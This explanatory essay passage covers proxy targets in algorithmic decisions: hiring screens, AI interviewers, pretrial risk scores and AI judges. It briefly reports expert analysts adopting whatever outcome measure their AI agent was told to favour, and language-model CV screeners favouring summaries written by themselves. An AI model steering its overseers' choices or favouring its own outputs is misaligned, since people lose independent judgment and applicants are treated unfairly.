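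Fewer than 1% of the patients in this dataset had been enrolled, so the error would probably do little damage here, but it would matter more for a programme that reaches many people. Zhang and Coston kept cost as the outcome, so their test doesn't show whether a language model would question that choice. The person checking the work may not question it either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose whichever outcome measure their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

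## Screening job applicants

Employers want to interview applicants who will do the job well, but their records rarely measure that. The records show who received an offer, how long each employee stayed and how supervisors rated them, and a screening model has to use one of these as its target. Care-management programmes had a similar problem when they predicted cost instead of need. Employers have several possible proxies, and each may favour different applicants.

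### Offers, tenure and ratings

Suppose an employer has time to interview one of four applicants, and has perfect forecasts for all of them.

| Applicant | Chance of an offer | Chance of accepting it | Chance of a hire | Years in the job, if hired | Supervisor's rating out of 3, if hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 24% | 1 | 2.2 |
| B | 40% | 80% | 32% | 2 | 2.0 |
| C | 25% | 90% | 22.5% | 5 | 2.1 |
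| D | 30% | 70% | 21% | 3 | 2.8 |

A model that predicts offers would rank applicant A first, who interviews well but has other options. One that predicts hires would rank B first, because B is more likely than A to accept an offer. One that predicts tenure would rank C first, perhaps because few other employers want C, and one that predicts ratings would rank D first. All four predictions are correct, so better data would not settle which applicant to interview.

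*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) compared two of these targets using 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in business and data analysis. A conventional model that predicted hires would have given 4.2% of interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants. A similar model that predicted offers would have given them less than 2%.

Supervisors' ratings come closer to measuring performance, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had one. Ratings, offers and hires depend on managers' opinions, so a model trained on them can learn the managers' biases. Tenure is more objective, but it counts an excellent employee who leaves for a better job as a failure.

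### When managers overrule a test

Despite these problems, a score can improve on managers' choices. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test rated each applicant by colour, but managers could still hire those rated red. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Testing vs. Discretion*, employees rated green stayed 11% longer than those with moderate scores, and workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it.

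The more often managers overruled the test, the worse their hires were on average, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes rather than because they know something it doesn't measure. The comparison is between managers, so it doesn't show that every decision to overrule the test was a mistake.

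The main measure was how long workers stayed, which matters a lot in these jobs because new workers spend much of their time in paid training. A manager who accepted shorter stays to get better work would look bad by this measure. The study is therefore strong evidence that the test reduces turnover, but weaker evidence that it finds the best workers.

### Job interviews by AI

Unlike a test, an AI interviewer replaces the conversation on which a recruiter's judgment depends. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran an experiment with a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications in three months. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the 67,056 eligible applicants to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to human recruiters, and the rest to a group that could choose between the two.

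The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a test of language and reasoning. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results, scored the interview and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants assigned | AI interviewer | Human interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
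| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% | 12% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% | 17% |

The gain in retention came from more people starting the job. In both groups, about 82% of those who started stayed for a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes the AI group's starters as 6% more likely to stay, but that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started.

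There is little sign that recruiters made more offers after AI interviews simply because they lowered their standards. If they had, one would expect the new employees to do worse. But these employees stayed at the same rate, and in a revised version of the paper Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in their productivity.

A more likely explanation is that the AI gathered more useful information. It covered 6.8 topics per interview on average, compared with 5.5 for recruiters, who more often cut an interview short because the applicant didn't meet a requirement. Recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants the AI had interviewed, but put more weight on the language test when deciding about them. However, 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical faults affected 7% of AI interviews.

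The results come from entry-level jobs, and a month is a short time to judge a hire. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best. After the study, he took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company, which had no part in the analysis.

### A bonus for uncertainty

The company in *Hiring as Exploration* rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs. As with borrowers who are refused loans, nobody found out how they would have done. A model that always picks the applicants it predicts are the safest hires will keep selecting people like those the company hired before, and will learn little about anyone else.

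Li and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler who only plays the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one, so it is worth spending some money on the others. Their solution is to give applicants a bonus when the model has little evidence about people like them. Let $Y$ be 1 if the company would hire an applicant after an interview and 0 if not, and let $X$ be the applicant's recorded characteristics. The score is

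$$s(X)=\hat{E}[Y\mid X]+\alpha\sqrt{(X-\bar X)'\,V^{-1}(X-\bar X)}$$

The model uses it as follows:

1. It estimates the applicant's chance of being hired, $\hat{E}[Y\mid X]$, from the results of past interviews.
2. It measures how far the applicant's characteristics are from the average, $\bar X$.
3. It scales that distance by $V$, which records how much the characteristics varied among past interviewees. An unusual characteristic counts for more if few past interviewees had it.
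4. It multiplies the result by $\alpha$, which Li and colleagues set at 1.96, and adds it to the estimate. The total is roughly the most optimistic hiring chance that the data allow.
5. The company interviews the applicants with the highest totals. The model adds their results to its data and recalculates everything.

Suppose the only recorded characteristic is whether someone studied theatre, and 100 of 2,500 past interviewees did. The bonus is then about 0.19 for a theatre graduate and 0.01 for anyone else. A theatre graduate with a 15% estimated chance of being hired scores 0.34, while an applicant who didn't study theatre and has a 25% chance scores 0.26. After 300 more interviews with theatre graduates, their bonus falls to about 0.09. If their estimated chance is still 15%, they now score 0.24 and fall behind. If the interviews went better than expected, their estimated chance rises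 and may keep them ahead.

Li and colleagues tested the method on applications from January 2018 to April 2019, choosing as many people each month as the recruiters had.

| | Recruiters | Prediction only | Prediction plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic share of those chosen | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share hired after an interview | 10% | 32% | 27% |

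The 32% and 27% are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues inferred how those people would have done from interviewed applicants with similar records. This would be misleading if recruiters had noticed something in the CVs that the data leave out. The researchers could check for this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters were good at spotting talent, those who let fewer people through should have chosen better candidates, but their choices were no more likely to end in a hire. That makes the comparison with recruiters fairly convincing. The test was still a simulation, and the models could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed.

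Over these 16 months the bonus lowered the hiring rate from 32% to 27%. Later gains might make up for this drop, especially if the kinds of applicants who do well change over time. The increase in Black and Hispanic interviewees would last only if enough of them turned out to be good candidates, because the bonus shrinks as evidence comes in.

Exploration also can't correct a bad target. Here the model counts an applicant as a success if the company's own interviewers chose to hire them. If those interviewers are prejudiced against a group, the model will select more of its members for interviews but count their rejections as evidence that they were poor candidates. The models' scores generally rose with performance ratings while recruiters' preferences did not, which is somewhat reassuring, but ratings were available for only 296 people, too few to settle the question.

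### How applicants adapt

Applicants also respond to screening. Employers used to learn something from a good cover letter because writing one took effort, and capable people found it easier. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs. They used a language model to grade, from 0 to 18, how well each written proposal for a coding job fitted the advertisement.

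Before ChatGPT, a proposal graded one standard deviation higher for its match to the advertisement helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26. After March 2024, it was worth about $15. These figures understate the fall because the grades had become more spread out. An extra point on the scale was worth about $9 before and $3 after. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that matched the job better had generally taken less time. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since the grade still measured how well a proposal matched the advertisement, but employers could no longer learn much from it about the worker.

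Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers won 19% fewer jobs and the least able fifth won 14% more, but nobody has observed such a change. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the introduction of the AI tool on the same site and found no evidence of a change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed. This doesn't refute the simulation, since these overall figures could stay the same while different people win the jobs.

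Employers did change how they chose applicants. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52%, while the correlation between workers' reputation on the site and replies rose by 22%. Reputation is harder to fake, but newcomers don't have one. Employers who rely on it may therefore make the same mistake as a model that picks only safe hires.

Experiments elsewhere also suggest that AI makes applications less informative. Columbia Business School reports that AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less skilled ones by 4–9%. Applicants don't necessarily benefit. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved weaker applicants' letters but didn't get them more interviews, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters.

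When an employer screens CVs with AI, an applicant's choice of AI writing tool can affect the score. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes simulations in which language models chose between CVs with a summary written by a person and CVs with a summary of the same candidate written by the screening model. Candidates with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The three models tested, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But if the preference persists, applicants could improve their chances by guessing which model the employer uses and writing with it, without being any better at the job.

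### What one applicant's score leaves out

Even a score that nobody could manipulate would rate applicants one at a time, while the value of a hire often depends on who else is on the team. Suppose a team of analysts has two vacancies. The best applicants are two programmers, who would contribute 90 and 88 points on their own, and someone good at explaining results to clients, who would contribute 80. If the second programmer would add only half as much because much of their work duplicates the first's, the two programmers together would contribute 134 points. The first programmer and the communicator would contribute 170, so an employer that hired the two highest scorers would get the worse team.

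Applicants also decide whether to take the job. In the Philippine experiment, more than nine in ten people accepted their offers, but over a quarter of those who accepted never started. A model that predicts hires will give a lower score to anyone likely to refuse, even if a higher salary or a different schedule would change their mind. A forecast alone doesn't show what effect those terms would have, just as it doesn't show a lender the effect of changing an interest rate. The score also doesn't measure whether the job would be good for the applicant, who might do better to decline it.

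Applicants care about the procedure too. When Jabarian and Henkel let applicants choose an interviewer, 78% chose the AI, but they knew that a person would make the decision, so the result doesn't show that they would let a machine reject them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cites two studies in which applicants rejected by an AI thought better of the organisation if a human manager had reviewed the decision.

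### Discrimination law and the Workday case

US employment law bans disparate treatment and also restricts disparate impact, so an employer whose screening test has much lower pass rates for one group must be able to show that the test is necessary for the job. Congress wrote the disparate impact rule into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so an agency can't remove it by changing its regulations, as the CFPB did for lending. European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

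These rules affect how an employer could use the uncertainty bonus. The version described above used race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, and could give someone a larger bonus for belonging to a group that the company had rarely interviewed. Li and colleagues also tested a version without this information. The Black and Hispanic share of those chosen fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 10%, and the estimated hiring rate fell only slightly. Removing race doesn't guarantee equal results, because other information, such as where someone studied, can correlate with it. An employer still has to compare how often the model selects people from each group.

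The US lawsuit Mobley v. Workday concerns whether the company that supplies screening software can also be liable. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

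Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the California-based company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries. *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the claims, which include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law. The ruling doesn't decide whether the software discriminated against anyone.

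## Releasing or detaining people before trial

After an arrest, a US judge has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law leaves guilt to the trial and gives the judge fewer things to consider than an employer has when hiring. State laws vary, but Liu, Raji and colleagues explain that judges typically weigh the risks that the defendant will flee or commit a crime if released. The question is narrower in New York City, where *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes judges as predicting whether a defendant would fail to appear in court.

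Deciding whether to detain someone before trial looks like an umbrella problem. Someone in jail can't skip a court date, so nobody needs an experiment to find out how detention affects attendance. The judge only needs to predict what the defendant would do if released. Three of the four researchers who listed bail as an umbrella problem in 2015 later tested the idea with two colleagues in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018).

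### The New York study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a Bureau of Justice Assistance policy digest, describes the method in the study's 2017 draft. The researchers used more than 500,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Their model predicted failure to appear from information that judges also had, such as the charge and the defendant's criminal history, but not from race or ethnicity. They then ranked defendants by predicted risk and simulated a court that jailed the riskiest.

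If the simulated court jailed as many people as the real judges did, missed court dates fell by up to 24.7% and other crimes fell by 11.1%, according to the digest. If it instead accepted the same crime rate as the judges, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people. The word "crime" is misleading here because it includes missed court dates.

The judges did worst with the highest-risk defendants, releasing about half of those in the top 1% of predicted risk. People in this group missed court 3.6 times as often as defendants in general, and police rearrested them 2.4 times as often.

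### Forecasts about people who stayed in jail

These records have selective labels, meaning they show whether defendants came to court only for those whom judges released. Suppose judges release 20-year-olds whose parents come to the hearing and jail those who arrive alone. If the file doesn't mention parents, a model trained on released defendants will learn that 20-year-olds are reliable. It will then recommend releasing the 20-year-olds who arrived alone, whom judges had good reason to jail.

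Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using differences in how strict judges are. New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. They could take the people a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all on record, and ask what would have happened if the court had also jailed the riskiest of them.

In an invented example, two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict judge 80.

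| | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 10 with the highest predicted risk | 80 | 12 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 6 with the highest predicted risk | 84 | 14 |

The strict judge jails ten more people than the lenient judge and prevents four missed court dates. Jailing the ten people the algorithm ranks as riskiest among those the lenient judge released prevents six, because the records show that six of them failed to appear. The algorithm could also match the strict judge's 14 missed dates by jailing only six more people than the lenient judge. These comparisons don't require guessing whether anyone who was in jail would have appeared.

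However, the method can only add people to the lenient judge's jail list. It can't show what would happen if the court released someone on that list. The algorithm also benefits from whatever the lenient judge noticed about the first ten people, so the example tests the judge and the algorithm together. Re-ranking all defendants releases some people whom even lenient judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate their behaviour from released defendants with similar files. The claim that the algorithm ranks people better, which the comparison between judges supports, is therefore on firmer evidence than the 41.9% estimate of how many people a court could safely release.

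Selective labels also make it hard to audit a system that a court already uses. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy among released people may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they give auditors a way to check whether another algorithm would be more accurate for both of two groups, and no less fair, no matter how the jailed people would have behaved. If one exists, the court has reason to replace its system even though it can't say exactly how accurate either algorithm is.

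### What else a judge may care about

A judge who disagrees with the algorithm may have made a bad forecast, but may also have been pursuing another aim. Let $p$ be the chance that the defendant misses court, $c$ the harm if they do, and $d$ the harm that jail does to them and their family. Jailing them is worthwhile when

$$p\,c > d$$

The algorithm ranks people by $p$ alone, which gives the right order only if $c/d$ is the same for everyone. Suppose a shoplifter with a job and two children has a 40% chance of missing court, with $c=1$ and $d=0.5$. A man with no job or family who is accused of a serious assault has a 20% chance, with $c=3$ and $d=0.3$. The judge should release the shoplifter, since $pc=0.4$ is less than $d=0.5$, and jail the other man, since $pc=0.6$ is more than $d=0.3$. An algorithm that could jail only one of them would choose the shoplifter. Someone who scored the judge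 on missed court dates would count the judge's decision as a mistake.

The target does not include the harm of jail, which can be large and sometimes falls on innocent people. In 1975 the US Supreme Court noted that detention before trial can take away people's jobs and income, damage their family relationships and make it harder for them to prepare a defence. Many detained people plead guilty because prosecutors offer a sentence equal to the time they have already spent in jail, which lets them go home at once.

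Kleinberg and colleagues tested two of the aims that judges might have, preventing crime (especially violent crime) and racial equity. In the simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, which judges might have tried to reduce by accepting more missed court dates. To test racial equity, the researchers changed the release rule so that Black and Hispanic people made up no larger a share of those in jail than of all defendants. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, missed court dates still fell by 23.0%, compared with 24.7% without the restriction.

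These results make it hard to argue that the judges deliberately accepted more missed court dates in exchange for public safety or racial balance. But such tests can only cover aims that someone can name and measure. A judge who tried to keep parents with their children, or who doubted the evidence against a defendant, could still appear to predict risk poorly. If the law does not allow judges to act on such reasons, the decision would be improper, but not because the judge had misjudged the risk.

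Even the racial equity test covers only one idea of equity. As Narayanan (2025) recounts in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants who did not reoffend. Yet the score was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. An example shows how both can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those labelled high-risk reoffend and 20% of those labelled low-risk do. If 50 people in the first group are labelled high-risk, 20 of the 60 who don't reoffend get the wrong label, or 33%. If only 25 people in the second group are labelled high-risk, 10 of the 70 who don't reoffend get the wrong label, or 14%. A better forecast might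 reduce the error rates in both groups, but the choice between equal calibration and equal error rates is a judgment about fairness.

Ashesh Rambachan has tried to detect judges' forecasting mistakes without first deciding how much weight each aim deserves. He compares defendants who are alike in everything the judge might care about except risk. However much a judge values liberty, it makes no sense to release the riskier of two such people and jail the safer one. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports his results from 758,027 New York City decisions. The choices of at least 32% of judges were inconsistent with maximising any expected payoff of the kind he considered. This is stronger evidence of mistakes than a comparison with an algorithm alone, though the researcher still has to list what a judge might care about. The test doesn't show that the other judges,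 up to 68%, were mistaken.

### Risk scores in the hands of judges

A court can use an algorithm without handing over the whole decision. When New Jersey almost eliminated cash bail in 2017, it required judges to consider an algorithmic risk score but left the decision to them. According to Liu, Raji and colleagues, more than 60% of Americans live in places where courts use such tools. The tools' effects are hard to isolate because jurisdictions often adopt them alongside other reforms.

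Judges may ignore the score. ideas42 (2021), a behavioural science organisation, interviewed New York judges about the city's earlier risk assessment. Hearings set aside no time for the assessment and nobody argued for it, whereas the judge heard from the other participants in person. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring its judges to consult a score. The economist Megan Stevenson found that they changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly and the judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes rose along with releases, so Kentucky did not achieve gains close to those in the New York simulation.

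When a score changes judges' decisions, the reason may be the recommendation that many tools attach to it, rather than better information from the forecast. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separated the two effects using a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice will get less blame if the person commits a crime.

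The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* points out that a recommendation turns a forecast into an action, such as money bail for one group but not another. As with a bank's fraud threshold, whoever sets the cutoff makes a judgment about payoffs. If Albright is right, they also make one kind of mistake less damaging to the judge.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared judges' decisions with and without a risk score. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran it, and the work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that D’Amour discusses analyses its results. Random assignment solves part of the selective labels problem in a neat way. Let $N$ be the share of defendants who would behave well if released, and let $R_1$ and $R_0$ be the shares whom judges released and who did behave well, with and without the score. The shares whom judges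 detained needlessly are then $N-R_1$ and $N-R_0$, and the difference between them is

$$(N-R_1)-(N-R_0)=R_0-R_1$$

Nobody can observe $N$, but it is the same in both groups, so it cancels out. If 70% of defendants were released and behaved well when judges saw the score, and 68% when they didn't, the score prevented two needless detentions per 100 defendants.

In Dane County, showing judges the score did not make their cash bail decisions more accurate, and following the score automatically would have done worse than leaving the decision to the judge. Dane County used a simple points system, while the New York researchers trained a machine learning model on hundreds of thousands of local cases, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The trial covered only one county, but it shows that a court can't assume its tool will make better decisions than its judges just because a different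 tool did so elsewhere.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had long had a risk score and often overruled it. They defined misconduct as missing court or being arrested for a new crime. They compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants, because a direct comparison would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people on purpose.

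They estimated the algorithm's results by extrapolating from the pattern across judges. Suppose 70% of defendants score below some cutoff. Judges who release 80% of this group see misconduct from 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 13%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases the whole group gives 14%. An algorithm that released everyone below the cutoff would therefore release 70% of all defendants, with a misconduct rate of about 14%. A judge who also releases 70% of all defendants but has a misconduct rate of 16% is doing worse than the algorithm.

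On average, overruling the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had picked cases to overrule at random. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, which makes it less likely that the weaker judges were just trying to prevent one of these at the expense of the others.

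The two groups of judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar files, but they differed in how they used information that wasn't in the file. A second model predicted each judge's decisions from the file alone. The better judges made better decisions than this model predicted, so they must have known something useful that wasn't in the file. The weaker judges made worse decisions than predicted, which suggests that the extra information mostly misled them.

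In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money than the weaker judges, who relied more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk.

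In Meehl's broken-leg example, a person is right to override a prediction because they have decisive information that the algorithm lacks. Most of the judges who thought they were in that position were wrong. Letting every judge override the algorithm therefore loses much of its advantage, but banning overrides would lose the knowledge of the best judges. Courts could do what Meehl proposed and record how each judge's overrides turn out. This would take many cases per judge, and the better judges are hard to identify from their characteristics alone. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but were otherwise similar to the rest in background, politics and experience.

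Some of the better judges' success may have come from changing what defendants did rather than from forecasting it. These judges were much more likely to order drug treatment or mental health counselling, which may have helped people stay out of trouble. The umbrella comparison holds only when the choice is between jail and unconditional release. If a judge can also order supervision, treatment or money bail, the court needs to know what effect each of these has.

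### Jail for something that hasn't happened

Even a court with an excellent risk score and judges who used it well would still be jailing people who have not been convicted, to prevent something they have not done. Narayanan calls this a form of "precrime" and points out that the debate about its legitimacy is separate from the debate about racial bias. One argument against it is that the state should treat people as responsible agents who can still choose to obey the law. A person's risk score may be high because other people with similar records missed court, even though that person has not chosen to do so. Narayanan doesn't take a side on precrime, but he wants people to debate it instead of assuming that a score without racial disparities would be just.

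More accurate forecasts would mean fewer people jailed unnecessarily, but there would still be many. If 15% of defendants miss court on average, then at 3.6 times that rate, 54% of the riskiest 1% in New York would miss court. A judge who jailed the whole group would also jail the 46% who would have come, and could not tell which ones they were. A trial can examine evidence of what the defendant did. Someone jailed on a forecast can challenge the facts in the file, but can hardly prove that they would have come to court.

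The usual reply is that judges already jail people on predictions, and that their predictions are worse. In a *Yale Law Journal* article on racial inequality in risk assessment, Mayson argues that the inequality comes from prediction itself, which always relies on the past, so rejecting algorithms is at best a superficial remedy. A judge who looks at an arrest record relies on the same past as the software.

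This is a good reply to someone who wants to keep detention based on risk but leave the forecast to judges. It doesn't justify the detention. If jailing people for what they might do is wrong, then judges doing it badly is a reason to do less of it. The New York figures can support that conclusion too, since a court could use better forecasts to jail far fewer people without more missed court dates. But it could also jail just as many people and have fewer missed court dates. The algorithm is equally suited to both policies, and choosing between them requires deciding how many people who would have come to court the state may jail to keep one person from missing it.

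## Deciding a legal case

A judge who releases someone before trial later learns whether that person came to court, but nothing that happens after a ruling on the case itself shows whether the ruling was correct in law. For example, if a court rules that an insurer has to pay for a crash, a higher court may reverse that decision, but the reversal is another ruling that could also be wrong.

In a mock trial at the University of North Carolina, AI systems served as the jury in a re-run of a real case against a teenager. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* reports that they acquitted, although a judge had convicted the real defendant and an appeal court had upheld the conviction. Comparing the verdicts can't show whether the AI jurors weighed the evidence more carefully than the judge or missed something.

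Anyone building an AI judge has to choose a target, such as predicting what a court will decide in a pending case or agreeing with past rulings. The parties are entitled to a ruling that is correct in law, but no database records which rulings are correct, so both targets are only proxies.

### Holmes, Hart and the official scorer

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the law as prophecies of what courts will in fact do. He asked readers to imagine a bad man who cares nothing for morality but wants to avoid prison and paying damages. Such a man only needs to know how the court will rule.

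His lawyer needs the same forecast. Suppose a client is suing for $100,000, a trial would cost $15,000, and the chance of winning is 40%. Going to trial is worth $25,000 on average, so the client should generally take any settlement above that. The forecast barely affects how the court rules, which makes this close to an umbrella problem. However, past cases have selective labels, because those that settle never get a ruling.

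The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a judge can't be making a forecast of this kind. A judge treats a legal rule as a reason to decide one way, and not as evidence of what judges are likely to do. To see the problem, suppose a judge forecasts their own ruling, $f$, and then issues a ruling $d$ that matches it. The error is

$$|d-f|=|f-f|=0$$

whatever $f$ was. The judge could have ruled for either side and the forecast would have been perfect.

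Hart compared courts to the official scorer in a game. Players can predict the scorer's calls, and the calls are final, but the scorer is still trying to apply the scoring rule and can make mistakes. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, it would be a different game. A machine trained to match the scorer's calls would learn the scorer's mistakes along with the rule.

A court could avoid the circle by having a machine forecast what a good human judge would decide. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even an accurate forecast would come from correlations between features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. The circle also returns if the machine replaces the judges it was trained to predict. Before 1954, a model trained to agree with US rulings on racially segregated schools would probably have kept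 upholding segregation, and its rulings would then have become training data for the next model.

### What judgment prediction measures

*Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023), by Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride, reviewed more than 150 papers on "judgment prediction" and concluded that only about 7% actually predicted court decisions. A common flaw is that the model's input comes from the published judgment. Judges know the outcome when they write their summary of the facts, and may emphasise the facts that support it. A lawyer advising a client before the hearing doesn't have this text, so high accuracy on these tests is weak evidence of how well a system would forecast a pending case.

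An accurate forecast may depend on which judge is deciding. *The Judge Variable* (2025) compared models trained on individual judges' past decisions with a general model trained on the decisions of many judges. The specialist models predicted better, although the general model had far more cases to learn from. A specialist model is useful to a lawyer who knows which judge will hear the case, but it doesn't help a court that wants to treat like cases alike, because it copies one judge's habits.

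Averaging over many judges removes some of those habits. Nobody knows the correct sentence, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' sentences with the average of judges' sentences. All the models were closer to the average than the judges were. The paper argues that this puts the models closer to any plausible correct answer, and so suggests that they can sentence more accurately than judges.

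If judges as a group are too harsh or too lenient, a model can be closer to their average than a typical judge is, yet further from the right sentence. Suppose five judges give 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 years for the same crime. Their average is 4 years, and they differ from it by 0.4 years on average. A model that gives 4.3 years differs from it by only 0.3. But if the right sentence is 3 years, the judges are wrong by 1 year on average and the model by 1.3. The study is therefore better evidence that the models were consistent than that they were right.

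### The "Judge AI" experiments

Experimenters can get around the missing answer by changing the law in a mock case and seeing whether the decision changes. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the briefs made the defendant sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Each judge saw one of the four combinations.

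The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, although law professors had expected it to matter more. The rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), by the same researchers, reports that the experiment had the opposite result with students at elite US law schools.

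Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to GPT-4o. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much like the students. The researchers tried to make it rule more like a judge by telling it to consider sympathy, or by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), it acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. So GPT-4o was also a poor forecaster, in Holmes's sense, in this case.

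*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up by Posner and his co-authors, tested AI models on a different case, which Klerman and Spamann had given to federal judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). The case was a dispute over a car accident, and the judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied, using either Wyoming's fixed rule or South Dakota's more flexible standard. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally expected answer every time under both the rule and the standard, though some other models made errors.

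| Case | Who decided | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes appeal | 31 federal judges | None detected | Strong |
| War crimes appeal | 91 law students | Strong | None detected |
| War crimes appeal | GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |
| Car accident | 61 federal judges | Weak at best | None detected |
| Car accident | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Followed every time | None |

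### Better at law, or missing part of judging?

If sympathy is irrelevant, a machine that ignores it applies the law more faithfully than the judges did. A likeable defendant shouldn't get a better result than a dislikeable one who did the same thing. Posner and Saran lean toward favoring the human judges. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) quotes their argument that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. They add that GPT decided almost exactly as the students did, so it must be the worse judge unless students are better judges than professionals.

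This argument is weaker than it looks. Professionals may be better judges because they are good at assessing witnesses or running a trial, and still be too easily swayed by a likeable defendant. The experiment also didn't test whether judges depart from precedent to avoid an injustice, since being likeable doesn't make someone's conviction unjust. If the judges had good reasons for treating the two defendants differently, we might expect them to give those reasons in their written decisions. But they discussed precedent and policy there, and never mentioned the defendants' characteristics.

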